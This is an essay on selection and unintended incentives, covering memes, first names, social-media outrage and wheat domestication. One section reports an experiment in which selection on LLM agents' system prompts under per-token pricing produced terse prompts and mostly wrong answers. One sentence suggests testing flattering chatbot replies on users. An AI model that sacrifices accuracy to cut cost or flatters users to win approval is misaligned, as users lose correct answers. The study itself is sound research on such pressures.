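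Whether the offspring also change depends on how far the traits are inherited together. Each trait's response has a direct part, which is its genetic variance times its selection gradient, and an indirect part from every other trait, which is the genetic covariance between the two traits times the other trait's gradient. Arnold used this to study garter snakes in California, which have more vertebrae inland than near the coast. According to Holsinger, about half of the difference in tail vertebrae came from selection on body vertebrae. That conclusion assumes that selection caused the difference, but populations that live apart also diverge through drift.

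Regression can only control for traits that somebody has measured. Svensson gives the example of a bird population in which males with long tails mate more often. Females may prefer long tails, or healthy males may both grow longer tails and win more mates. Malte Andersson settled the question for the long-tailed widowbird by cutting some males' tails and gluing extra length onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more. A company could run a similar experiment on a chatbot by adding flattery to some replies, leaving their content otherwise unchanged, and counting how often users prefer them.

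### A market that never priced accuracy

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran an experiment in which selection on one trait ruined another. In each run, a population of 20 AI agents answered arithmetic questions that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on the same large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question.

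Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (fragment of text) they produced. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same language model write a variation of that survivor's prompt. There were ten runs of 25 rounds under each set of rules.

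The agents had no memory, no feedback, and no information about the payment rule or the possibility of bankruptcy. The model rewriting the prompts had no information about the market either. This rules out strategy as an explanation, so the experiment is a clean case of an as-if incentive.

At the start, the average agent lost heavily in both markets. In the accuracy market, where its initial accuracy was 37 per cent, it lost about 215 units a round, and in the token market it lost 209. To break even, an agent had to be right four times out of five in the accuracy market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market.

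| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The agents in the token market came to use few tokens and were almost always wrong, although accuracy did not affect survival in that market. Language models do better at arithmetic when they write out their working, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as high (0.78) in the neutral condition, where neither trait affected survival, so the correlation came from the model and not from the markets. In Sober's terms, there was selection for short answers, which led to selection of wrong ones.

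The evolved prompts are in plain English, so anyone can read what was inherited. Late prompts in the accuracy market described "a rigorous mathematics assistant" and contained instructions to work step by step and double-check. Late prompts in the token market described "a silent calculator", with instructions not to show any reasoning, including "Do not write a single word" in one prompt.

The neutral condition tested the effect of rewriting by itself. In every round, rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two agents that were also chosen at random. Prompts still varied and were still inherited, but their success did not affect which ones survived. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. After correcting for the 12 tests they ran, the researchers did not find this rise statistically significant (*p* = 0.117). With only ten runs, though, this is weak evidence that rewriting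 had no effect, and they accept that the model may tend to write more elaborate prompts each time. Such a tendency would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation.

Part of the gain in the accuracy market may have come from rewriting, although accuracy there still ended significantly higher than in the neutral condition. Subtracting the neutral condition's rise from the accuracy market's would probably overcorrect, because the accuracy market replaced fewer than one agent per round on average and so did less rewriting. If rewriting also tended to raise accuracy in the token market, selection had to overcome that effect to bring accuracy down to 10 per cent. The researchers attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection. The exception is the rise in token use in the accuracy market, which was not significantly greater than in the neutral condition.

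The family trees show why a baseline is needed even when one variant has clearly won. In the token market, the descendants of one of the 20 founding agents made up 93 per cent of the final population on average. By the formula for spread, that is an advantage of about 25 per cent per round. But the leading family in the neutral condition reached 32 per cent, which the same formula converts to an advantage of about 9 per cent, even though no family there had an advantage. The 9 per cent comes from picking the winner afterwards. Anyone who calculates the "fitness" of a hit song or a dominant product from its success alone makes the same mistake.

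Pilgrim and colleagues say the experiment shows that this can happen. They used one model and one kind of task, and chose some settings after a pilot, including the population size and the instruction for rewriting prompts. Written working helps a great deal in multiplying large numbers, but charging for text should do little harm to accuracy on tasks where extra text adds nothing. They also did not test a market that priced both traits, as many real customers do when they pay for an answer and complain if it is wrong. They expect inaccurate agents to fare badly where somebody checks the work, but in some fields nobody checks it, sometimes because nobody can.

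## Memes and the explanations that compete with selection

Pilgrim and colleagues could rerun their market with selection switched off to see what changed anyway, but nobody can do that with the history of a tune. Someone who thinks a tune spread because people found it easy to copy has to rule out other explanations using whatever records survive, which has proved hard in fifty years of argument about memes.

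Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that people copy from one another, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. He regarded memes as replicators in their own right. If they are, an idea can spread because people readily pass it on, whether or not it does them any good. One of his examples was celibacy. A gene that made its carriers celibate would soon die out, but a celibate priest can still persuade boys to become priests.

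Dennett turned this into a general warning. An idea spreads as long as people keep passing it on, so its popularity doesn't show that it is true or useful, as people tend to assume. A chain letter can spread just by threatening bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain. Chvaja (2020) notes in *Why Did Memetics Fail?* that writers on memes call this kind of built-in instruction to pass the message on "evangelism".

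The psychologist Susan Blackmore argued in *The Meme Machine* (1999) that imitation at first helped people to leave more children, but that once people had brains equipped for imitation, ideas could spread at their expense. In *Gene and Meme* she applies this argument to the European witch persecutions, which killed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people. Her reading is plausible because suspects under torture named other people as witches, so each trial supplied both new suspects and new "proof" that witches existed. But a harmful belief can also persist because it suits the people in charge, or because nobody has yet abandoned it, so the harm alone doesn't show that selection favoured the belief.

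### Chance: the case of first names

First names are useful for testing the role of chance in popularity, because governments have recorded them for over a century and hardly anyone makes money from them. In *Random drift and culture change*, Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) asked how much of the popularity of first names random copying could explain by itself.

Their model has *N* individuals, each with a name. At every step, *N* new individuals replace the old ones. Each newcomer invents a name with a small probability *μ*, and otherwise copies the name of someone picked at random from the previous step. No name is better than any other, yet individuals come to share names. The probability that two randomly chosen individuals have the same name is 1/(1 + 2*Nμ*), which is one in five when *N* is 250 and *μ* is 0.8 per cent.

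When the researchers ran the model for 1,000 steps, most names disappeared and a few became enormously popular, although nobody could have predicted which. The results followed a power law, in which the proportion of names with a given share *v* of the population is

*P*(*v*) = *C*/*v*^*α*

where *C* and *α* are constants. American names followed one too. In a sample of 6.3 million people from the 1990 census, *α* was 1.73 for men's names and 1.93 for women's. Men's names with ten times the share were therefore about 54 times as scarce, and women's about 85 times.

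The model also links *α* to the supply of new names. The census sample contained 3.5 times as many women's names as men's, and from that ratio Bentley and colleagues calculated that *α* should be 0.13 higher for women. It was 0.14 higher in separate records of baby names by decade and 0.20 higher in the census itself.

The model shows that a name can be thousands of times more popular than most others without having any quality that the others lack, so popularity by itself is no evidence of merit. But the model doesn't rule out selection, because, as Bentley and colleagues pointed out, selection in changing conditions often produces the same patterns as chance. They also warned that "neutral" applies only to the names in use. Names that no parent would consider never enter the records, so parents may be rejecting a great many possible names while choosing indifferently among the rest.

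A better test is to follow each name through time. Under random copying, a name's expected share next year is the same as its share this year, so its share should wander up and down without a lasting direction. *You Name It* (Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues, 2012) found that Norwegian first names instead rise and fall in smooth waves over decades. Yet when the researchers ignored the order of events and counted only how many names had each level of popularity, the result fitted the curve for random drift almost perfectly.

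Norwegian surnames provided a neutral baseline for the country's first names. Children traditionally took their father's surname, so nobody selected it, and the shares of surnames such as Brekke and Moe show little more than random fluctuation. Outside events explain few of the waves in first names. In about 1,000 series covering 120 years, Kessler and colleagues found only five sudden jumps, three of which followed royal births. They suggest that parents judge how common a name is from the people they know, who may have been born 5 to 40 years ago, and so keep choosing it after it has become common among babies.

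Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, measured the pressure using records of 245 million Americans. Names given to about 1 in 10,000 babies grew by 1.4 per cent a year on average, while names given to more than 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6 per cent. They rejected random copying (*p* < 0.0001), which would make both figures zero. At 1.4 per cent a year, a rare name would take about 50 years to double its share, which is too slow for parents to notice.

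A name has this advantage only while it is rare, so "Sarah" lost it when many parents chose the name. Biblical names, however, did better than other names at every level of popularity. They make up nearly 40 per cent of the most common group of names and 2 per cent of the rarest. That is good evidence of selection *of* biblical names, but parents may have chosen them for their meaning or sound, or because a grandparent had the same name.

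Bentley and colleagues had also fitted a random-copying model to the decoration of pottery from early farming villages in Germany. Shennan later returned to the subject with Kandler. They followed changes in pottery decoration in early Neolithic Central Europe and concluded that random copying did not describe them adequately (Kandler and Shennan, 2013).

### Rebuilding instead of copying

In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that a chain of events can link many nearly identical versions of something without anyone having copied it in the sense that memetics requires. For it to count as copying, the later version must also get its likeness from the earlier one. Laughter is contagious, and one person's laugh sounds much like another's, but people don't learn how to laugh from whoever set them off.

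Sperber imagined a game in which each player sees a drawing for a few seconds, then redraws it from memory for the next player. A meaningless scribble would soon change beyond recognition, but a five-pointed star would still be recognisable as one after ten players. Dawkins had explained such cases by saying that people copy the instructions for making a thing, not its accidental details. Sperber replied that nobody in the game receives any instructions. The star remains stable because the players use what they already know to recognise it, work out what the last player meant to draw and correct the wobbly lines.

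Dan Sperber used the word "attractors" for the forms that things move towards as people rebuild them. In the Price equation, attraction is part of the transmission term, as is the forgetting in Nettle's simulated songs.

An experimenter can separate attraction from selection by having each singer teach only one other person. Each version then leaves one copy, so selection cannot occur. If elaborate tunes still become simpler along the chain, the singers' minds are responsible. If the tunes change in no consistent direction along the chain but become simpler when people can choose whom to learn from, selection is the better explanation.

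Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution with mathematical models, accepted that people rebuild ideas but denied that this makes selection unimportant. Suppose people tend to think of the moon either as a lump of rock or as a being with feelings, and anyone who hears something in between drifts towards one or the other. These two attractors explain why only two versions of the belief exist, but not why neighbouring villages hold different ones, which may depend on whom people in each village listen to. Strong attractors can therefore make ideas behave more like genes, by sorting them into a few distinct types.

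Their other argument is that a population can preserve a tradition even when individuals copy badly. Suppose a tune has two versions, everyone starts with the first, and a learner mistakes one version for the other 20 per cent of the time. If each learner listens to one singer, the share who sing the original falls to 80 per cent after one generation, 68 per cent after two and 54 per cent after five. If each learner instead listens to eleven singers and adopts the version that most of them seem to sing, only about 1 per cent get it wrong in the first generation, because a learner who still mishears one singer in five will rarely mishear most of the eleven. The share who sing the wrong version stays below 2 per cent after that.

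This reply works when there are several attractors or when people learn from many others, but not when one attractor is much stronger than the rest. If everybody turns every tune into the same simple one, it makes no difference whose version they heard, and selection between versions explains nothing about the result.

### Design, and stories told afterwards

Some tunes are catchy because a composer made them so. An advertising jingle, for example, may have had its hook from the first draft and become well known because a company paid to broadcast it thousands of times. To test this explanation, an investigator would look at the composer's drafts and the broadcasting records, compare the jingle with others that had as much airtime, and check whether people kept teaching it to one another after the advertisements stopped. A hook is better evidence of selection if it built up gradually, through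 changes that different singers made without planning the result, than if the composer wrote it before anyone had heard the tune.

People can usually think of a reason why a trait would have spread, even without a designer. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) criticised biologists who stopped once they had found a plausible one. The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces between the arches that support the dome of St Mark's in Venice. A dome on rounded arches has to have such spaces, and artists used them for mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had designed the building around them.

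Gould and Lewontin described a study in which David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs while the resident males were away. He did this once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards, at intervals of ten days. The returning males attacked the dummy, and to a lesser extent their mates, most often the first time. Barash argued that a male has more to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid, when the rival might still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin suggested instead that the males had simply learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing the dummy to a male for the first time after his mate had laid.

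Another team later repeated the experiment, with some changes, on a closely related species and found that the males never attacked their mates. The team proposed that replacement mates might be scarcer in this species, so a male that drove his mate away would risk not finding another. With that addition, both results agreed with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked, "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study?" They objected that researchers treated agreement with the theory as enough to settle the question. The proposal about scarce mates might still be right, and someone could check it by counting unpaired females.

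Stories about memes are at least as easy to invent. A simple tune that spreads can be explained as easy to remember, and a complicated one as surprising enough to hold people's attention. One way to test such a story is to ask whoever proposes it to name the feature that matters, predict which of a set of unfamiliar tunes people will pass on, and say which result would count against the prediction, all before seeing the results.

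### Why memetics faded

Bruce Edmonds, an editor of the *Journal of Memetics*, saw the danger while the journal was still running. In *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (Edmonds, 2002), he asked his colleagues for three things. The first was one conclusive case with a physical copying mechanism, long unbroken lines of accurate copies, a measured reason why some variants did better than others, and numbers that agreed with results such as Price's equation. The second was a theory of when memes explain more than people's own interests do. The third was a simulation in which imitation emerged without the programmer building it in.

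Edmonds thought nursery rhymes might provide the case. Children learn them by heart, rhyme and metre help keep the copies accurate, and printed versions go back hundreds of years. Almost any rhythmic words would send a child to sleep, so the rhymes that survive may simply be the easiest to remember. He contrasted them with the fact that the 192 bus from Stockport goes to central Manchester. One passenger may tell another, but the chain of retelling is short because people go back to the timetable. This information lasts because it is true, so a theory of memes adds nothing to the explanation.

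The journal closed in 2005 for lack of good submissions. Chvaja counts 41 original studies in its eight years. In its last issue, Edmonds separated a broad approach, which uses evolutionary ideas to study culture, from a narrow one, which relies on a close analogy between memes and genes. He thought the narrow approach had failed because it had produced no substantive results. The blog post *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) recounts the distinction and agrees with him.

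Chvaja blames an assumption that memetics inherited from Dawkins's defence of the selfish gene, that evolution needs distinct units. Because of it, supporters of memetics spent their effort on what a meme was and whether it existed inside or outside people's heads. They also made a central claim, without enough evidence, that ideas spread regardless of their carriers' reproductive success. Researchers in the rival field of gene–culture coevolution began at about the same time, but they built and tested models of when learning from others is beneficial without waiting for agreement about units.

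These researchers kept Darwin's conditions and accepted that harmful ideas can spread, but they tried to specify when this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* gives an early example from Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who wanted to explain why birth rates fell among Italian women in the nineteenth century. If daughters learned what family size to want only from their mothers, a preference for small families would become rarer, because women who had it would raise fewer daughters. If daughters also learned from neighbours and teachers, the preference could still spread. Dawkins's example of the celibate priest also depends on people learning from those who aren't their parents, which researchers can check by asking who learns from whom.

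Blackmore herself wondered in 2019 whether the two fields had become the same. Chvaja quotes her as writing that, if so, "I might as well give up on memetics!"

### How likes teach outrage

Social media provides much of what Edmonds asked for, since it records who posted what and how others responded. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When a user's outraged tweets had drawn more likes and shares than usual, the user tended to express more outrage the next day, though twice the usual response predicted an increase of only about 2 to 3 per cent.

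The researchers could not tell from the tweets alone whether the likes were responsible, because a scandal can produce both outrage and an appreciative audience for it. They therefore ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter, where they controlled the likes. Participants learned to choose outraged posts when those posts earned more approval. They also followed the habits of the people around them. On the real Twitter, likes made less difference to users whose networks were already full of outrage.

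The variants here are the different ways one person might post, and the selectors are the people who press "like". None of them has to intend to make anyone angrier. Rewarded behaviour becomes more common without anything having to reproduce, as in the training of a single AI model.

When people share a post, they copy it from person to person. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, combined 27 studies and found that messages were 12 per cent more likely to be shared for each additional word expressing both morality and emotion. The first study of the effect had estimated 20 per cent. The pattern has held up well, but most of the evidence compares messages that people chose to write, so a shocking event may have led people both to use stronger words and to share more.

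A larger test of likes gave mixed results. *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression* (Mirea, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 17 million Twitter posts by 7,736 users to see whether people posted more the day after they received more likes per post. After the researchers allowed for how much each user had posted the day before, likes predicted more posting in the first group of users, made no significant difference in the second and predicted less posting in the third. The researchers suggest that the third group differed because its members received few likes to begin with. In all three groups, likes did more to encourage posting among people who reported depression or more severe symptoms of it. The study measured how much people posted, not how angry they were, so it doesn't contradict the finding about outrage, but it does show that we shouldn't assume a like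 strengthens whatever behaviour came before it.

Outrage may also spread without achieving what the sender wanted. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study of over a million posts linking to Change.org petitions. Outraged posts attracted more attention, but outrage did not significantly increase the number of signatures. According to Neuroscience News' *Moral Outrage Goes Viral, But Doesn't Drive Action Online*, posts that stressed a shared identity and people's power to act gained more signatures but less engagement. The senders of outraged posts got what they wanted if they were seeking attention, but if they wanted signatures, this is the separation that Dawkins proposed, in which a form of words spreads and the people who use it gain little.

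### Does the tune want to be hummed?

Researchers have good records of one kind of tune and have directly compared the rival explanations for its spread. Young Savannah sparrows on Kent Island, off eastern Canada, learn their songs from other birds. In the 1980s a few males began to sing a series of clicks, which replaced an older cluster of high notes over the next three decades. *Cumulative cultural evolution and mechanisms for cultural selection in wild bird songs* models the change as starting with two innovators, or 2.9 per cent of the study population. Chance could plausibly produce such a change in a population of about 70, but under random copying a variant's probability of eventually taking over equals its starting share, which for the clicks was about 1 in 35. The researchers also modelled a preference for songs because they were common or rare, and concluded that selection for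 the clicks explained the replacement better than either chance or that kind of preference. When they later played recordings to the birds, songs with more clicks drew stronger responses from both sexes.

Few human tunes have passed a comparable test. Nursery rhymes are strong candidates because children learn them from people who learned them as children. If the versions that are easiest to remember gain more learners, and the singers' own corrections don't explain the change, "the tune wants to be hummed" fairly describes an as-if incentive.

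A chart hit doesn't usually need humming to stay in circulation, because people who forget the tune can play the recording again. Humming may still advertise the song, but someone would have to show that it brings in new listeners and that more hummable songs gain more of them. Without that evidence, saying that a hit "wants" to be hummed means only that many people like humming it.

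## Whether wheat domesticated people

Domesticated wheat depends on people to sow it, because its ripe grain stays on the ear until somebody threshes it off. Billions of people also depend on wheat, and some writers have concluded that the plant is in charge. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *Sapiens*: "We did not domesticate wheat. It domesticated us."

The idea that wheat domesticated people combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people changed wheat's genes without meaning to. The second is that wheat changed people, which could mean their genes, their way of life or their numbers.

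### How harvesting changed the ear

Darwin's idea of unconscious selection covers people who keep their best plants for seed and eat the rest, with no thought of altering the crop. It also covers people who don't compare plants at all, but gather and sow in a way that lets some plants leave more seed than others. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, argue that unconscious selection let Darwin connect the breeder's deliberate choices to natural selection. On their reading, he had good reason to think it might change a breed more than deliberate selection does, because no goal limits what it can alter.

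Wild wheat sows itself when its ripe ears shatter into spikelets, arrow-shaped pieces that slip through dead leaves into the soil, where ants and rodents are less likely to eat them. A few mutant plants have ears that stay whole, which is a handicap in the wild because the grain remains on the stalk, where grazing animals can find it.

Suppose people harvest a stand after some of its ears have ripened. Much of the grain from the shattering plants is already on the ground, while the tough-eared plants still hold all of theirs. The harvest therefore contains a larger share of tough-eared grain than the stand did. If people sow some of the harvested grain on fresh ground, the share is higher in the new field too, and the next harvest raises it again.

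How fast tough ears spread depends on how much grain the harvesters lose. Suppose one plant in 1,000 has tough ears, and people bring home 90 per cent of the grain from those plants but only 50 per cent from the others, whose ears shatter. The odds that a plant has tough ears then multiply by 1.8 each year, and tough-eared plants make up more than half of the field after 12 years. If people harvest earlier and bring home 89 per cent of the grain from the shattering plants, reaching half takes about 620 years.

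Nobody in this example looks for tough ears, but the result depends on how people harvest and sow. If they cut the ears green, before any have shattered, they collect both kinds equally. If they shake ripe ears over a basket, they mostly collect grain that falls easily, and sowing it favours shattering. If they eat the whole harvest, including the grain from tough ears, and let the stand reseed itself, next year's plants come from the fallen grain. The as-if incentive to hold on to ripe grain exists only where people harvest late and sow what they harvested.

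### Twenty years or two thousand

Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies concluded that people could have domesticated einkorn, one of the first wheat crops, in 20 to 200 years (reported in Peleg, Abbo and Gopher, 2022, *When half is more than the whole*). By the formula for spread, the domesticated form would need an advantage of about 58 per cent a year to rise from 1 to 99 per cent of the crop in 20 years, and about 5 per cent a year to do so in 200.

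The archaeological record suggests a much slower change. Archaeologists distinguish the two kinds of ear by the scars on charred fragments, because a spikelet that falls by itself leaves a smooth scar and threshing leaves a rough one. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, put the earliest widespread signs of cultivation in south-west Asia between 9700 and 8700 BCE. Tough ears became dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BCE, at least 1,200 years later and maybe more than 3,000. An advantage of less than half a per cent a year would be enough to take tough ears from 1 to 99 per cent over 2,000 years.

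With an advantage that small, chance could have mattered. Allaby, Ware and Kistler (2018), in *A re‐evaluation of the domestication bottleneck from archaeogenomic evidence*, calculate when random drift changes a variant's share as fast as selection does. For plants that mostly fertilise themselves, as wheat does, the two are equal when the effective population multiplied by the advantage is about 3.5. With an advantage of half a per cent, that is an effective population of about 700. Chance could therefore have decided whether tough ears spread in a small isolated plot, but it poorly explains why they spread in one cereal after another.

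Early farming practices may explain why selection was so weak. Scars on barley from el-Hemmeh, a settlement in southern Jordan, led earlier researchers to suggest that people there harvested it green. Allaby and colleagues also cite evidence that early cultivators kept restocking their seed from wild stands, which would have brought shattering plants back into the fields.

Unconscious selection could have taken 20 years or 2,000, so the dates alone can't confirm it. But if it happened, tough ears should have spread fastest where people harvested late and resowed from their own stores.

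### The case for deliberate domestication

Shahal Abbo and Avi Gopher believe that people domesticated wheat quickly and on purpose, in one small region, using what they already knew about plants. With Zvi Peleg, they argue that the scars don't reliably show how long domestication took.

The argument rests on the genetics of wild emmer, the ancestor of durum wheat. Emmer has two copies of the gene that makes ears shatter, one in each of the two chromosome sets it inherited from different ancestors. When a mutation disables one copy, the top half of the ear shatters and the bottom half stays whole, so one ear has both smooth and rough scars. People who reached a stand of such plants late in the season would have found mostly bottom halves. An archaeologist who counted the scars from that harvest could mistake a wild stand for a domesticated crop.

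These half-tough plants would also have been much easier to notice than fully tough ones, which need both mutations. Peleg and colleagues searched wild emmer in Israel for 20 years without finding a fully tough plant, though an earlier researcher had reported one. They did find half-tough plants, including extensive stands on Mount Gilboa after a heatwave in April 2021. Foragers who knew the plants well could have spotted such a stand and taken their first seed from it.

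The criticism of the scar counts is serious, but it doesn't fully explain the record. Changes in harvest dates would raise the counts in some years and lower them in others. People across the region would have had to harvest later and later to produce a rise lasting many centuries. The objection also applies less to barley, because disabling either of two genes makes the whole ear tough. Whitlam and colleagues found wild-type barley at el-Hemmeh and nearby Sharara before 8700 BCE, and domesticated barley at el-Hemmeh after 7500 BCE. Nobody has data from el-Hemmeh for the 1,200 years in between, so a rapid change could have happened there unseen. The case for a slow change depends on comparing many sites.

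If a few hand-picked plants had founded a crop, its genetic diversity should have dropped sharply at the start. Allaby and colleagues looked for such a drop in ancient DNA from barley, maize and sorghum and did not find one, though they had no ancient wheat to test.

Even if Abbo and Gopher are right about the half-tough stand, the foragers who chose it would have been thinking about an easier harvest and could not have pictured a crop that no longer sowed itself. In *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants*, Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2025) argue that early cultivators could not have fully anticipated the cumulative effect of their actions, and that selection became more conscious as planting in prepared plots became routine. Rye entered cultivation later, after growing as a weed in other crops. The people who took it up were already farmers and probably selected it deliberately,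 and it changed faster than earlier crops. How much people foresaw may therefore have depended on their farming experience.

### Bigger seeds that nobody was eating

Domesticated cereals also have larger grains than their wild relatives. Since people eat the grains, it is hard to tell whether farmers chose the big ones. Kluyver, Jones and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Unconscious selection drove seed enlargement in vegetable crops* by weighing the seeds of plants that people grow for their leaves, roots or tubers.

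They compared traditional varieties of seven vegetables with their closest wild relatives. The domesticated seeds were heavier on average in all seven, by between 20 per cent and 2.5 times. If domestication had no effect, the chance of all seven differing in that direction would be one in 128. The individual differences were statistically significant for carrot, lettuce, cassava, potato and sweet potato, but not for beet or parsnip.

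Farmers might have preferred large carrot seeds because they are easier to sow, and some people may once have grown carrots and lettuces for their seeds. Neither explanation works for cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes, which farmers grow from tubers or cuttings. Kluyver and colleagues suggest two others. One is that seedlings sometimes come up by themselves in a field, and those from larger seeds compete better and are more likely to survive and enter the crop. The other is that seed size may be correlated with a trait farmers wanted. In potatoes, for example, plants with a genetic tendency to heavier seeds also tend to yield more tubers.

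Domestication enlarged the seeds of cereals and pulses by between 14 per cent and 15.2 times, more than it enlarged those of vegetables. Deliberate choice, or some effect of harvesting, may therefore have added to whatever enlarged the vegetable seeds. The study shows that a crop can change substantially in a trait that farmers had no reason to want, but not how much of the change in wheat came about that way.

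Large grains can also appear without selection, because a single genotype may produce different plants in different conditions (developmental plasticity). Whitlam and colleagues tested for this in barley from their two Jordanian sites. They measured 228 grains and analysed the carbon in some of them to find out how much water each plant had while its grain was forming.

Evidence from el-Hemmeh counts against reading large early grains as a sign that tilling selected for them. Archaeologists had often read them that way, on the theory that big seeds cope better with deep burial. But the weeds in the early samples were typical of ground that was not tilled every year, and average grain size hardly changed when tough-eared barley replaced the shattering kind. Grains that had grown in wetter conditions tended to be larger, though water accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in size.

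In the Price equation, the effect of a wet year belongs to the transmission term, as the puppies' diet did. Genes still mattered, because the barley at Sharara had smaller grains than the barley at el-Hemmeh despite wetter conditions. Kluyver and colleagues weighed seeds almost all from plants grown in shared conditions, so the differences they found are largely genetic. The two studies are compatible if water enlarged some early grains and selection later made large grains hereditary, the order Whitlam and colleagues propose for cereals. They also hypothesise that the larger grains encouraged people to manage the plants more closely, and so helped tough ears to evolve.

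### Three versions of the plant's side

*The Origins of Agriculture* (1984), by the archaeologist David Rindos, was the fullest early statement of the idea that plants and people shaped each other. People who eat a plant also scatter its seeds and protect it from competitors, often without planning to. The variants that do best under this treatment become more common near people. These variants provide more food, which supports more people, who scatter and protect more plants. The cycle can continue without either side intending anything. Rindos called it coevolution and compared it with the relationships other animals have with plants.

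The journalist Michael Pollan applies the idea to history in *The Botany of Desire*, which tells the stories of the apple, the tulip, cannabis and the potato from the plant's point of view. He describes agriculture as "something the grasses did to people as a way to conquer the trees" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, *The Botany of Desire*, 2001). Pollan knows that grasses have no plans. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *Coevolution and Artificial Selection*, he compares domestication with the exchange between bees and apple trees, in which "consciousness needn't enter into it on either side".

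Harari gave a darker version, in which wheat succeeded by "manipulating" people. He called the agricultural revolution "history's biggest fraud" and argued that farmers worked harder than foragers and ate worse, while wheat, once a wild grass in the Middle East, spread around the world.

Rindos described domestication as a cycle, Pollan as a bargain and Harari as a swindle. All three descriptions need evidence that plants and people each affected how the other multiplied. Calling it a bargain also requires evidence that both gained, while calling it a swindle requires evidence that people lost and that something about the plant misled them.

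### Did farming change human genes?

The most literal way for a crop to change people is through natural selection. Saliva contains amylase, an enzyme that begins to break down starch. People differ in how many copies of the amylase gene they have, and those with more copies generally produce more of the enzyme. In *Diet and the Evolution of Human Amylase Gene Copy Number Variation* (2007), George Perry and colleagues found that people from populations with starchy diets had more copies on average.

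Those populations included the Hadza of Tanzania, foragers who eat starchy roots and tubers, and the Japanese, whose traditional staple is rice. If selection produced the difference, the selective pressure came from starch, which people can get from many plants. Researchers working with ancient DNA have since found that versions of the gene region with extra copies became more common in western Eurasia over the past 12,000 years. This supports selection during the farming era, but farmers also migrated, and the effects of diet are hard to separate from those of migration.

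Dairying is a clearer parallel. The gene variant that lets adults digest milk has become common in several herding populations, including the Toda, whose figures illustrated the formula for spread. People began keeping animals for their own reasons, and this changed which human gene variants left more copies.

So farming probably did select among people, but that isn't domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication in biology by control over reproduction. Farmers choose which wheat to sow, but no plant or cow controls which people have children. Wheat also depends on people more than they depend on it. Domesticated wheat can't persist for long without people, but a person with few amylase genes can live on wheat, and a person with many can live without it.

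### Why farmers didn't go back

Farming mainly changed what people stood to gain or lose. A foraging family can move on and leave little behind, but a family that has cleared and sown a field and stored grain loses months of work if it leaves before the harvest. Such gains and losses are incentives in the ordinary sense, and the people they affect can see them.

Harari points out that "domesticate" comes from the Latin for house, and that people are the ones who live in houses. But at el-Hemmeh, people were already living in stone and mud buildings while their cereals still had wild ears. More than a thousand years later, when domesticated emmer was the main crop there, people had rectangular stone buildings several metres high. Farming may have given them reasons to build more, but domesticated wheat can't have caused people to settle there in the first place.

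Population growth made it harder to return to foraging. Suppose a valley can feed 1,500 foragers, and 1,000 people there take up farming. At first, they could all go back to foraging. But if their numbers grow by only 0.1 per cent a year, they pass 1,500 after about 400 years and reach 2,700 after 1,000. If they returned to foraging then, nearly half of them would have to leave or starve. No generation chose this outcome, and each may have acted sensibly given the number of people it had to feed.

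Cemeteries provide evidence of such growth. The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel found that the proportion of children and teenagers among the dead rose sharply in many regions after farming began. Populations with high birth rates have many young people, so he inferred that women were having more babies. The rise could also mean that children were dying at a higher rate, and both may have happened.

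Abigail Page and colleagues (2016) compared Agta women in the Philippines who moved camp often with those who had settled and done more farm work. The settled women and their children had poorer health, and more of the children died, but the settled women still had more surviving children because they gave birth to more. The Agta are modern people, so the study isn't direct evidence about the Neolithic, but it shows that a way of life can spread while making its followers less healthy.

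The skeletons of early farmers often support Harari's claim that farmers were worse off. In *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, researchers from many regions reported more signs of infection and poor nutrition among farmers than among the foragers before them. James Wood and colleagues cautioned in 1992 that such signs are ambiguous. Disease takes time to mark a bone, so a marked skeleton may belong to someone who survived an illness that killed others quickly. The claim is therefore plausible for many places, but the skeletons don't prove it everywhere.

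If farmers were less healthy but raised more children, who gained from farming depends on what we count. Farming increased the number of copies of human genes and of the genes for tough ears, but it may have left many farmers in worse health. Biologists who call domestication a mutualism, as Allaby and colleagues do, are counting reproductive success, while Harari is counting the quality of people's lives, so both can be right.

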